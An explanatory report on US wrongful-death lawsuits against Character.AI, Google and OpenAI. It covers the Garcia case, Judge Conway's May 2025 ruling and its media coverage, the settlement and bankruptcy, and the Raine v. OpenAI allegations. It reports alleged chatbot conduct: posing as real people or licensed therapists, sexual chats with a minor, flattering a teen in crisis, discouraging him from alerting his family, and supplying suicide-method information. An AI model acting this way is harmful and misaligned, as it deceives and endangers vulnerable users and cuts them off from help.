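# Reuters on wrongful-death and harm lawsuits against chatbot makers

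## The first lawsuit against Character.AI and Google, October 2024

Since October 2024, US families have sued AI chatbot makers, alleging that conversations with the chatbots contributed to the deaths of their children and other relatives, or harmed them in other ways. Many of these are wrongful-death suits, civil cases in which relatives or an estate claim that someone's fault caused a death. The best-known early case concerns Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. Many people used it as a companion chatbot, one built or used for friendship, romance or emotional support. Brendan Pierson (2024), in *Mother sues AI chatbot company Character.AI, Google over son's suicide*, reported for Reuters on October 23, 2024 that a Florida mother, Megan Garcia, had sued the company and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, that February. Raine v. OpenAI,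 the best-known case about ChatGPT, followed in August 2025.

According to Pierson's summary of Garcia's account, Sewell began using the app in April 2023, soon withdrew to his room, quit his school basketball team and grew attached to a chatbot modeled on Daenerys, a character in *Game of Thrones*. Garcia alleges that he mentioned thoughts of suicide to the chatbot and that it repeatedly brought the subject up again. These remain allegations, since the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 and no jury heard the evidence.

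A news agency's court reporters watch the dockets, write up a filing or ruling within a day or so and ask both sides for comment. Other outlets subscribe to the agency and republish its articles. Garcia sued on a Tuesday, and Pierson's article was on Investing.com the next afternoon, with statements from Character.AI and a Google spokesperson. Other outlets made small changes. TechCentral's *Mother sues AI chatbot maker over son's suicide* (2024), in South Africa, had a new headline and the credit "Agency Staff". Dawn's *Mother sues AI chatbot company Character.AI, Google over son's suicide* (2024), in Pakistan, used British spelling in a quotation from the court papers. These versions are not independent reports, so they can't be relied on to supply anything Pierson left out.

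Pierson correctly dates the filing to Tuesday, October 22, the date on the court's stamp on Garcia's 93-page complaint in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024). Axios' *Florida mom sues Character.AI over her teen son's death* (2024) wrongly gives Wednesday, as does the press release from her own lawyers, Tech Justice Law Project's *New Federal Lawsuit Reveals Character.AI Chatbot's Predatory, Deceptive Practices*.

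### The app and its ties to Google

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded Character Technologies, the company behind the app, in November 2021. Both had just left Google, where they worked on LaMDA, a large language model (software that learns patterns from huge amounts of text to produce new text) for open-ended conversation. According to Garcia, they had wanted Google to release LaMDA, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Character.AI opened to the public in September 2022. Two years later, the company counted about 20 million users, Pierson noted. Chatting was free, and users could pay $9.99 a month for faster responses and extra features.

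Anyone could make a character on Character.AI by entering a name, a tagline, a description of up to 500 characters, a greeting and a free-text "definition", which usually contained sample dialogue. The maker could keep the character private, share it by link or publish it to everyone. After the maker's greeting, the company's model wrote everything the character said, and the maker could not read what it wrote to other people.

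Much of the case depends on that division of labor. Garcia argues that a user-made character only adds a little context to a model that the company trains and controls, and that the model can override it. Her lawyers created a character whose definition barred it from ever telling a story, and it told one at the first request. But users could also rewrite a chatbot's replies, and the word "edited" then appeared underneath. The company cited that feature in one of its first responses to the suit.

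Character.AI became a Google Cloud customer in May 2023. In August 2024, Google took a non-exclusive license to the startup's language model technology and rehired both founders, as Cai (2024) reported for Reuters in *Google hires top talent from startup Character.AI, signs licensing deal*. Character.AI did not disclose the sum, but Garcia, relying on press reports, puts the deal at $2.7 billion.

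Garcia alleged that Google had contributed enough money, staff, intellectual property and AI technology to be a "co-creator" of the app. Pierson reported the "co-creator" claim but did not include the phrase that precedes it in the complaint, "upon information and belief", which lawyers use for things a plaintiff believes but cannot yet document.

Her lawyers later argued two routes to Google's liability, and the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025) sets out the test for each:

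- A company that supplies a component is liable if the component was itself defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it took a substantial part in building the component into the product, and doing so made the product defective and caused the harm.
- A company that aids someone else's wrong is liable only if it actually knew of the wrong and gave substantial assistance. Routine business services do not count.

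### The complaint, claim by claim

Pierson named three of Garcia's claims: wrongful death, negligence and intentional infliction of emotional distress. He left out the first two of the complaint's eleven counts, both for strict product liability. The omission is forgivable in a same-day report, but those counts were the part of the case with the widest reach because they raised the question of whether a chatbot is a product.

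Strict product liability makes a maker liable for harm from a defective product without proof that it was careless. According to Privacy World's *Artificial Intelligence and the Rise of Product Liability Tort Litigation* (2024), the plaintiff generally has to show that someone sold a defective, unreasonably dangerous product and that it caused physical harm. The law developed around physical objects, but Garcia argues that it also covers the app, because the company mass-markets identical copies through app stores and nobody would call the app merely an "idea" or "information". The defendants denied that the app is a product.

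A **design defect** is a fault in how a product was planned rather than in how one unit of it was made. Garcia points to training data full of toxic and sexual material and to features that made the software seem human: dots that suggest typing, filler sounds such as "uhm", realistic voices, and characters that insisted they were real people when users asked. She also lists safer designs that she says were feasible, including an adults-only service, parental controls, clear warnings in the app and a version without the humanlike features. Elsewhere in the complaint she objects to a chatbot's use of the word "I", an argument a jury could easily reject while accepting the one about parental controls.

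To prove failure to warn, the plaintiff must show that a maker knew or should have known of a danger and did not tell users. Garcia alleges that the founders knew the risks from Google's safety objections. Yet the app's store rating was 12 and over until about July 2024, when it rose to 17 and over. She argues that the change proves a warning had been possible all along. She says she would have kept her son off the app if she had known of the danger.

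To prove negligence, a plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused harm. Garcia repeats her design and warning claims as negligence claims, against Character.AI alone. The facts are nearly the same, but a jury would judge the company's conduct instead of the product's condition, which is the test under strict liability. Garcia also pleads negligence per se, which requires breach of a law meant to protect people like the victim from the kind of harm that occurred. She cites a Florida statute on the online exploitation of children and alleges that chatbots engaged in sexual exchanges with Sewell although he had mentioned his age in chats.

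Garcia's claim of deceptive trade practices falls under Florida's consumer law, which covers practices likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to the consumer's detriment. The deception has to be probable, not just possible. Near the top of his article, Pierson quoted an allegation that belongs mostly to this claim, that the company programmed the app to "misrepresent itself as a real person, a licensed psychotherapist, and an adult lover". Garcia says her son used at least two characters that claimed to be mental health professionals. She also alleges, on information and belief, that the company never tested whether such characters performed like a licensed therapist and hired no therapists to help find out. The company could point to a line on the chat screen: "Remember: Everything Characters say is made up!" Garcia replies that the print was small and that the characters contradicted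 it.

The wrongful death count alleges no separate fault. It claims that the wrongs alleged in the earlier counts caused the death, so it fails if all of those counts fail. The remaining counts cover a survivor action, the mother's loss of her son's companionship, the company's gain from his subscription and data, and the emotional distress claim, which requires outrageous conduct. Besides damages, Garcia asked for "algorithmic disgorgement", an order to delete models built on improperly obtained data.

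### The companies' replies

Character.AI said in a statement that it was heartbroken by the loss of a user and offered the family its condolences. CBS News' *Florida mother files lawsuit against AI company over teen son's death* includes a fuller response that was not in the Reuters report. Jerry Ruoti, the company's head of trust and safety, said the user had rewritten a number of the character's responses to make them explicit, and that the most graphic ones were the user's own words.

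Garcia had anticipated this objection. Her complaint acknowledges the "edited" label on some messages and states that its screenshots are unedited unless the label appears. She adds that only the company can see what the originals contained. Even if Ruoti was right, his point applies only to the sexual content, not to the allegations about suicide, false identities and the age rating.

A Google spokesperson said that the company had no part in developing Character.AI, and told CBS News that Google had not yet used the technology it licensed. A Character.AI spokesperson told Axios that the two companies had no ongoing relationship. That seems inconsistent with the license signed less than three months earlier, unless the spokesperson meant only that the companies were not working together.

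Character.AI announced new safety features the same week. TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations* went through them:

- a pop-up pointing users to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline when the software detects terms related to suicide or self-harm
- better detection and removal of inappropriate content, above all for users under 18
- the removal of characters that break the rules
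- a notice after an hour on the platform
- more prominent reminders that the AI is not a real person

Ruoti admitted to CBS News that until then the experience had been the same for users of all ages. When Futurism reporters tested several suicide-themed chatbots, the pop-up rarely appeared, even when they expressed urgent suicidal intent. Little had changed weeks later.

### Free speech, Section 230 and causation

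The defendants filed motions to dismiss in January 2025. A motion to dismiss asks the judge to end a case early, and the judge decides it as if the plaintiff's factual allegations were true. A plaintiff who survives one has shown that the claims are plausible as alleged but has not yet proved them. Chatbot makers have two possible defenses at this stage.

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech, and courts apply it to damages awards as well as bans. The defendants argued that chatbot output is speech that users have a right to receive, so it would not matter that a machine has no rights. ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* recounts one precedent, a 1980s lawsuit in which parents sued the singer Ozzy Osbourne over a song they blamed for their son's suicide. Character Technologies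 argued in its motion that the First Amendment had barred similar claims against other media for decades, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by the free-speech group FIRE.

Garcia tried to get around this by challenging the app's design rather than its ideas. That approach works well for the age rating or the typing dots, but less well for the messages, because the alleged harm came through their words. In May 2025 the judge declined, at that stage, to treat the output as protected speech.

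Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects websites from liability for what their users post, but not for content they create themselves. Garcia sought to avoid that defense from the start by alleging that Character.AI itself wrote its characters' replies. That seems the stronger reading for text the company's own model generates, though Axios considered the question open when she sued. It is weaker for a greeting that a user wrote or a reply that a user edited. The defendants relied mainly on the First Amendment and on the argument that the app is not a product.

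Even without either shield, Garcia would have had to prove that the defendants' wrong caused the death, meaning that the death would not have happened without it and that the link was close enough for the law to hold them responsible. Suicide rarely has a single cause. American courts have also often treated it as the person's own act, which can prevent an earlier wrong from counting as a legal cause of the death, with exceptions such as when the defendant had a duty to prevent the suicide. James Gatto, a lawyer quoted in the ABA Journal, doubted that a death would always make the company liable and said that cases would depend on questions such as whether there were safeguards.

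Garcia offers three pieces of evidence: her son's rapid decline after he began using the app, his therapist's view that he had some sort of addiction, and his conversations with the chatbots. The timing suggests a link but cannot rule out other causes. The therapist, who saw him five times in late 2023 and diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder, did not know about Character.AI and advised less time on social media. The final exchange is the most direct evidence. Garcia alleges that moments before her son's death, the chatbot sent messages urging him to "come home". She told CBS News that he believed he would be joining the character in its world. A defense lawyer would probably answer that the model was continuing a romantic role-play and that those words did not mention death.

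The failure-to-warn claim depends instead on what a parent would have done with a proper warning. Garcia says she would have stepped in, and her efforts to get her son help make that believable. Yet she also alleges that he got around his parents' limits by finding old devices and opening new accounts. She sees this as a sign of how dependent he had become, but the defendants could have used it to argue that a warning would have changed little. Her lawyers expected to learn more from the company's records of the chats, including the original text of any edited replies.

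## The May 2025 ruling on chatbot output and free speech, and how the Garcia case ended

On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando let nearly all of Garcia's claims go forward against Character.AI, its two founders and Google. The defendants had argued mainly that the First Amendment barred the whole suit. Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbots' output was speech "at this stage". She did not decide whether the First Amendment protects AI output, though several law firms and news sites reported that she had ruled it does not. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before she or an appeals court had resolved the question.

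### The free-speech defense

Conway's ruling (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, *Order*, 2025) concerns an amended complaint Garcia filed in November 2024. The defendants relied more on their users' right to receive what the chatbots wrote than on any right of their own to speak. Conway therefore had to decide whether the company could rely on its users' rights and whether the output was speech.

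Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights. A party to a lawsuit usually can't assert someone else's rights, but the Supreme Court has let sellers do so when a restriction on the seller would cut off customers' access. In 1976, for example, it let a beer vendor challenge an Oklahoma law that set a higher buying age for men than for women. Conway thought Character.AI was in a similar position. But she called the users' right to receive speech "purported", because it would apply only if the chatbot's output was speech.

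To show that chatbot output is speech, the defendants compared chatbots to the computer-controlled characters in video games and to conversations on social media. Conway replied that they had to explain how chatbots resembled those media, not just assert that they did. The Supreme Court protected video games in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) because games communicate ideas through devices such as characters, dialogue and plot. Garcia had proposed asking whether anyone intended to express something. Conway agreed with the defendants that courts use that test for conduct, such as burning a flag, but she inferred from it that words must also be expressive to count as speech.

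Conway then turned to Justice Amy Coney Barrett's solo opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media moderation. Barrett reasoned that when people write an algorithm to remove posts that take a particular position, the algorithm carries out their choice. She asked, but did not answer, whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and the tool works out what is hateful. Conway found Character.AI's output closer to the work of the AI tool "at this stage of the litigation". She gave no further reason, and cited a Florida decision in which another judge had declined to dismiss a claim while the law was unsettled and the case "in its infancy".

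### Was the app a product?

The defendants also argued that Character.AI was a service, not a product, which would have ended the strict product liability claims. Florida's strict liability rule lists examples of products, including a car, a water heater and a chair, but does not define the term. Courts generally refuse to treat ideas or words as products. In one case Conway cited, a mother could not bring a product claim over a video game that she said had inspired a player to stab her son.

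Conway allowed Garcia to bring product claims over alleged defects in the app, but not over "ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged defects included the lack of age checks or a way to report problems, users' inability to exclude indecent content, and the characters' human mannerisms. Conway added that the harmful conversations had been possible only because of these alleged defects, which gives a plaintiff a way to connect what a chatbot wrote to a fault in its design.

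Conway had fairly little legal authority for this. She relied on a 2022 decision by a Florida trial court, in a suit by someone a Lyft driver had hit, that Lyft's app was a product. She also cited a recommendation in a case against the dating app Grindr, but acknowledged in a footnote that the court there had never adopted it.

Law professors disagreed about the dividing line. Goldman (2025), in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, called it illusory, because nobody can describe an app's defects without describing what the app does, and because designing an app is a form of expression. Bambauer, in *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*, criticized Conway's treatment of speech but agreed with the dividing line, since it avoids the free-speech defenses that media companies usually raise against design claims. Bambauer's view fits age checks well, but Goldman's fits the human mannerisms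 better, because when a chatbot writes "uhm", the alleged defect is part of the text.

Goldman also argued that an app can't be defective for lacking age checks, because the First Amendment prevents the government from requiring them online. The Supreme Court weakened that argument a month later when it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*.

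### Why Google stayed in the case

Conway let Garcia proceed on both of her theories against Google, that it supplied a component and that it knowingly helped Character.AI do wrong. Garcia alleged that Character.AI's founders first built the underlying model at Google, that Google contributed intellectual property, and that the app could not have existed without the computing power Google supplied. Conway wrote that it would not have been enough for the startup merely to have used technology similar to what Google had made public.

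On the claim that Google knowingly helped the startup, Conway found it plausible to infer actual knowledge from Google's internal research on the dangers its language models posed to users. She also thought Google had done more than provide a routine service. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court had refused to hold Twitter liable for giving a terrorist group the same service as everyone else. Google's cloud service, by contrast, was available only to sophisticated customers, and Google had adapted it to the startup's needs.

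The knowledge allegation looks like the weaker one. Google's research concerned its own models, including LaMDA, rather than the app Character.AI later released. As Goldman pointed out, Google might have been able to show that one of the companies had since dealt with the problem. Goldman also worried that the component theory could make any company supplying a language model strictly liable for harm from someone else's app. Conway's reasoning was narrower because it relied on allegations of unusually close involvement, but other plaintiffs could make similar allegations about many cloud and licensing deals.

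### Which claims survived

Conway's order disposed of the individual claims as follows:

- **Negligence** survived. Under Florida law, a defendant is not liable for someone's suicide without a legal duty. Garcia argued that the company's control over its app was enough to create one, but Conway noted that she had cited no authority for this. Conway found a duty on a different ground: the defendants had released something that created a foreseeable risk, and they were in a position to control it.
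- **Failure to warn** survived. The founders objected that Garcia had not alleged a habit of monitoring her son's technology or reading warnings. Conway knew of no rule that required her to.
- **Negligence per se** survived, mostly because neither side had argued in any detail whether sexual text exchanges count as simulated sexual activity under the Florida statute.
- **Deceptive trade practices** survived because Garcia alleged that her son believed the characters were real. Conway noted that Garcia never specifically alleged that he believed the therapist characters held licenses, although the "licensed psychotherapist" allegation had featured prominently in Reuters' first report.
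- **Unjust enrichment** survived. Against Google, it rested on the allegation that Google had direct access to Sewell's data, which Conway said the evidence might disprove.
- **Intentional infliction of emotional distress** failed, and Conway did not let Garcia amend it. Florida courts typically require offensive physical contact. The alleged conduct was also directed at Sewell, and his mother was not present.

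The wrongful death claim went forward with the claims it depended on. The founders separately objected that a Florida court had no power over them. Garcia conceded that the ordinary rules gave the court no such power, but argued that the company was merely the founders' alter ego. Conway gave her 90 days to gather evidence on that point, after which the founders could renew their objection. They did so by August 2025, according to *Individual Defendants Push Jurisdiction Flaws In AI Product Liability Suit* (2025) in the legal newsletter Mealey's.

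### How news outlets and law firms reported it

Blake Brittain's same-day Reuters article, *Google, AI firm must face lawsuit filed by a mother over suicide* (2025), reported that Conway found the companies "failed to show at an early stage" that free-speech protections barred the suit. This is accurate, since Conway wrote that the defendants had to convince her that the output was protected speech and had not yet done so. Brittain left out her finding on users' rights and the distinction between app and content, so the article does not explain how the product claims survived.

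The Associated Press was also mostly careful. In *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*, Payne (2025) wrote that Conway had rejected the company's arguments "at least for now". But Payne also wrote that she had found that users have a right to receive the chatbots' "speech". Conway had found only that the company could argue that they do.

Others went much further. The law firm Mintz's *AI Law Moratorium Faces Senate Hurdles, and Federal Judge Limits Chatbots Free Speech* states that a federal judge had ruled for the first time that AI output "does not constitute protected speech", but later quotes the sentence in which Conway declined to decide. It also suggests that all the defendants could refile their motions within 90 days, when only the founders could, and only on the question of the court's power over them. Maruccia wrote in TechSpot's *Judge rules AI chatbot in teen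 suicide case is not protected by First Amendment* that free-speech protections "cannot apply to a chatbot". Maruccia added that Conway had stopped Garcia from suing Google's parent company, Alphabet, but Garcia herself had asked to drop Alphabet. The law firm Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) overstates the ruling in its headline but summarizes it accurately.

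Because Conway was only not yet persuaded that the output was speech, she could still have changed her mind, and the defendants could have raised the defense again at summary judgment, when a judge decides after seeing the evidence whether a trial is needed. She also did not consider whether the output, if it was speech, fell into a category that the First Amendment does not protect, such as defamation. A firm holding that AI output is not speech would have suggested that a government could restrict it however it liked, although a trial court's ruling would not have bound other judges.

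But the ruling was not neutral, because Conway did say which way she was leaning and the defendants lost their chance to end the case before Garcia's lawyers could demand documents. The law firm Davis+Gilbert described her as expressing skepticism, which is probably the best short description. Character.AI said in a statement to Futurism that the court was not ready to rule on all of its arguments.

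### The case against the ruling

Free-speech groups thought even this much was a mistake. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), a friend-of-the-court brief, argues that arranging words into intelligible messages is about as clear an example of speech as there is. Conway had observed in a footnote that a chatbot is not a person and has no constitutional rights. FIRE objected that nobody had argued otherwise. It argued that the rights in question belong to developers, who choose the training material and fine-tune the model toward the outputs they want, and to users, who steer it with their messages.

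The Center for Democracy & Technology and Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) illustrates the point about developers with ELIZA, an early chatbot. Its programmer, Joseph Weizenbaum, wrote a rule that made it respond to the words "my mother" by asking about other family members. He could not predict every reply, but he had written the rules that produced them. The example is less helpful for modern chatbots, whose developers do not write replies as rules, and the two groups relied more on the choices that go into training data, human ratings of draft answers, and standing instructions. They took no position on who should win the case.

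The critics' most precise objection concerns the Barrett opinion. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, points out that Barrett was asking whether a platform makes an expressive choice when software sorts other people's posts. Conway, however, had just accepted that *Garcia* concerned users' right to receive text that the software itself had written. A user's interest in reading something does not obviously depend on whether an editor chose it. This objection seems right, and Conway did not address it.

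Goldman partly blamed the defendants. They relied on their users' rights to avoid saying who had authored the chatbots' words, because an answer might have hurt them in a later defamation case. But they also gave up some of their strongest arguments and did not tell Conway whose speech it was.

FIRE's other main argument was about consequences. It asked whether, if AI output is not speech, a government could forbid chatbots to criticize officials, and whether people could still sue AI companies for defamation, which requires a statement. These are good objections to a holding that no AI output is speech, but they have less force against Conway's ruling because she did not hold that. FIRE's answer was that early rulings on a new technology can set the law for decades, citing a 1997 decision whose broad reading of Section 230 was adopted by hundreds of later courts.

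### The replies

Garcia's lawyers argued that the chatbot's outputs were "probabilistic computations" rather than speech, and that a listener's right depends on a human speaker (Law360, *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*, 2025). One of the lawyers, Matthew Bergman, later told Bloomberg Government that once a chatbot has some rough parameters, "it's on its own" (*AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, 2025).

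That argument is hard to reconcile with the rest of Garcia's case. FIRE quoted her complaint, which alleges that the defendants "design, program, train, operate, and control" all the characters. She could answer that a company can control how a model behaves in general without intending any particular sentence. But stressing the company's control makes the output look more like the company's expression.

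A better reply is that speech does not always escape liability. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, told Bloomberg that calling something speech doesn't stop it from also being incitement, a threat or sexual exploitation. She added that some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide. On this view, Garcia could still have a case even if most of what the critics say is right. Even AEI later published a version of this argument. Lyons (2026) wrote in *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability* that the First Amendment would not bar a defamation claim over a chatbot's false statements about a real person.

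The objection to Franks's view is that the exceptions are narrow. Eugene Volokh of Stanford's Hoover Institution told Bloomberg that *Romeo and Juliet* romanticizes teenage suicide, and that a jury should not get to decide whether that was unreasonable. But a chatbot, unlike a play, can answer one teenager's messages for months, and a court might well give weight to that difference.

Grigic's *TLPC Files Amicus Brief in First U.S. Case* summarizes a brief that a law clinic at the University of Colorado filed for three youth organizations. The brief replied on procedural grounds that Conway could not settle the free-speech question before the parties had gathered evidence about how the system worked. This argument is the closest to what she did, and it is a good defense of her decision to wait, though not of the reasons she gave.

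### The attempt at an early appeal

In federal court, a defendant who loses a motion to dismiss usually must wait until the case ends to appeal. A judge can allow an earlier appeal on a controlling and debatable question of law if the answer might end the case sooner. Character.AI asked for an earlier appeal, and FIRE, the two digital-rights groups and the trade group NetChoice, which filed jointly with Chamber of Progress, offered briefs in support. Mealey's *Judge Won't Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification* (2025) reported that in July 2025 Conway declined to accept any of the four outside briefs because she found them unhelpful.

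Garcia replied that the speech question might be important or controversial, but that an appeal would do little to advance her case. Conway refused the appeal for two reasons, according to the legal news service MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025). The suit would continue even if the higher court reversed her ruling, and that court would have to examine Garcia's factual allegations rather than decide a pure question of law. The first reason follows from Conway's product ruling, because a claim about missing age checks could survive even if everything the chatbots wrote were protected speech.

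### Settlement, bankruptcy and sale

In January 2026, Garcia, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the case. The companies also agreed to settle related suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. By then Character.AI had stopped offering minors open-ended chat.

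The settlement sets no precedent. Other lawyers can still cite Conway's order, but it decided only what Garcia could try to prove. No court determined whether the output was speech, whether the app was defective, what Google knew or whether the chatbot caused Sewell's death.

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026), which also noted the lawsuits over the deaths of young users. In November, 42 attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats, TechSpot reported in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, which still needed court approval. The company said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*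 (2026) that the service will keep running and that the buyer will receive user data, except for the accounts and data of users under 18.

Bankruptcy makes Google the more attractive target for families whose claims are still open. A filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against the bankrupt company, but the pause does not normally protect other defendants. People with injury or wrongful death claims generally rank behind lenders who hold collateral and share what is left with other creditors, though insurance may cover part of a claim. Any unpaid part of an earlier settlement would probably be treated the same way. If the business is sold under Section 363 of the bankruptcy code, the buyer usually takes it free of old claims. Conway's reasoning about Google may therefore be the part of her order that these families use most.

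The chats are also evidence, including evidence of what the chatbots wrote before any user edited it. A family still suing over a child's use of the app would want the court to make sure someone preserves the records the buyer is not taking.

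## Raine v. OpenAI and the coordinated ChatGPT cases, August 2025 to December 2026

On August 26, 2025, three months after Conway's ruling in Garcia's case, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, gave him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from turning to his family. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. The case later became part of a coordinated proceeding, which in California puts similar lawsuits from several counties before one judge. By December 1, 2026, the proceeding had grown to 33 cases.

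### What Reuters reported

Jody Godoy wrote the Reuters report and Leslie Adler edited it. Of two republished versions, Claims Journal's *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT's Role in California Teen's Suicide* lacks the opening paragraph, and Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Altman Sued Over ChatGPT's Role in Teen's Suicide* (2025) lacks the byline.

That paragraph is the weakest part of the report. It says Adam died "after ChatGPT coached him on methods of self harm" without attributing this claim to his parents. The rest of the article mostly makes clear that these are allegations. Godoy also wrote that the Raines were suing over "violations of product safety laws", which is imprecise. They rely mainly on strict product liability and negligence, which judges developed case by case, not on safety statutes.

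Godoy left out the Raines' message counts and most of their claims about safety testing. On the day of the filing, Hendrix (2025) covered both in *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* and credited The New York Times and NBC News with breaking the story.

### From homework to dependence

According to the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for help with geometry, chemistry and Spanish grammar. He also asked about universities and the rules for new drivers. Late that fall he wrote about loneliness and feeling nothing after his grandmother and his dog died. In December he told the chatbot that when his anxiety was bad, the thought of suicide calmed him. His parents object that the chatbot treated this as a common way to regain a sense of control, when a person might have urged him to get professional help.

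The Raines allege that by January 2025 the chatbot was giving their son information about suicide methods, sometimes along with crisis resources. By March he was spending nearly four hours a day on it.

The Raines also allege that ChatGPT came between Adam and his family. When he wrote that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it replied that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see". Later he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans where someone would find it and stop him, and the chatbot asked him not to. That exchange may be the Raines' best evidence on causation, because it suggests that Adam still wanted someone to step in and that a different reply might have made that more likely.

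Adam died on April 11, 2025, a few hours after his last exchange with the chatbot. His parents found the conversations when they searched his devices.

### The design and launch of GPT-4o

The Raines blame several features of GPT-4o, the model Adam used:

- **Agreeableness.** They allege that OpenAI built the model to flatter and validate users, even in a crisis. They quote OpenAI's admission that it "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". But OpenAI wrote that about an update it released two weeks after Adam's death, so the admission is weaker evidence about the version he used.
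- **Memory.** ChatGPT saved personal details from one conversation for use in later ones. OpenAI turned this on by default, and Adam left it on.
- **Humanlike manner.** The model wrote in the first person and expressed empathy.
- **Conflicting instructions.** OpenAI's Model Spec, its written rules for how its models should behave, told the model to refuse self-harm requests. The Raines allege that it also told the model to "assume best intentions" and not to ask users what they intended.

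The Raines trace the conflicting instructions to a rushed launch. They allege that OpenAI moved the release up to May 13, 2024, a day before a Google event, and squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week. They also allege that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. They quote employees who criticized the process, but some of the criticism came from a team that tests for catastrophic risks. The criticism is good evidence that the launch was rushed, but it doesn't show that a longer review would have found the problem with self-harm conversations.

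In August 2025, OpenAI published test results in which GPT-4o scored 100% on handling requests for self-harm instructions in single-message tests, but 73.5% in longer conversations. The Raines infer that OpenAI had originally tested the model almost entirely with single messages. Harder requests, rather than conversation length, could explain part of the drop, but Adam did use ChatGPT in long conversations.

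### The flagged messages

The Raines allege that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and that ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. OpenAI's moderation software, which scores messages for categories such as self-harm and violence, flagged 377 messages, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. According to the Raines, OpenAI's systems never ended a conversation or notified his parents.

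It is unclear how the Raines got these scores. They allege that OpenAI's systems tracked Adam in real time, but that November, lawyers in related cases wrote that formal evidence gathering had not begun in any of the suits, including this one. OpenAI offers moderation software to outside developers, so the Raines' lawyers may have run the chats through it. If so, the scores show what OpenAI could have detected, which helps the design claim, but not what it knew at the time.

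The figure of 1,275 is also easy to misread, because it presumably includes messages that pointed Adam to a suicide hotline. The software gave the last photograph he uploaded a self-harm score of zero, although the Raines allege that the photograph plainly showed his intent. That score is evidence of a defect, but it weakens the argument that OpenAI ignored an alarm from its own systems that night.

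### Claims and remedies

The complaint has seven counts. Two allege strict product liability, for a design defect and for failure to warn, and two allege negligence on the same grounds. The other three are unfair competition, wrongful death and a survival action, which lets an estate pursue claims the dead person could have brought. The plaintiffs also bring every count except unfair competition against Altman personally.

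California has two tests for a design defect. A product fails the first if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and the second if the risks of the design outweigh its benefits. The Raines rely on both. To show that a safer design was feasible, they point out that ChatGPT already refused requests for copyrighted text. That shows OpenAI could make the software refuse, but recognizing a request for a book is easier than working out that someone asking ambiguous questions is in danger.

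In their unfair competition count, the Raines cite the California law that makes it a crime to deliberately aid, advise or encourage a suicide. It will be hard to prove that OpenAI acted deliberately, because its software generated the messages.

Besides damages and a refund of Adam's subscription, the Raines want a court to order OpenAI to:

- verify users' ages, and require parental consent and offer parental controls for minors
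- end conversations automatically when suicide or self-harm methods come up, and build in refusals that users cannot get around
- tell parents when a minor expresses suicidal thoughts
- warn users about psychological dependency, and stop marketing to minors without safety disclosures
- submit to quarterly audits by an independent monitor

Godoy mentioned only the age checks, refusals and warnings. Like Garcia, the Raines also ask for the deletion of models built on minors' conversations.

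### The October amendment

On October 22, 2025, the Raines filed the *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint* (2025), with a more serious accusation: that OpenAI had deliberately removed a rule that would have protected Adam. They rely on three versions of OpenAI's instructions:

- From July 2022, the guidelines told ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm.
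- From May 8, 2024, five days before GPT-4o's release, the Model Spec told it to give users space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support and provide crisis resources when applicable. It was not to "change or quit the conversation".
- On February 12, 2025, OpenAI left self-harm off its list of disallowed content and put it under a heading about taking extra care in risky situations. The rules still barred the model from encouraging or enabling self-harm.

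The Raines describe the 2022 rule as a ban on any discussion of suicide, which is broader than the words they quote. They also kept the first complaint's allegation that the Model Spec required ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests. The two claims are consistent only if OpenAI dropped a rule against discussing suicide but kept one against helping with it.

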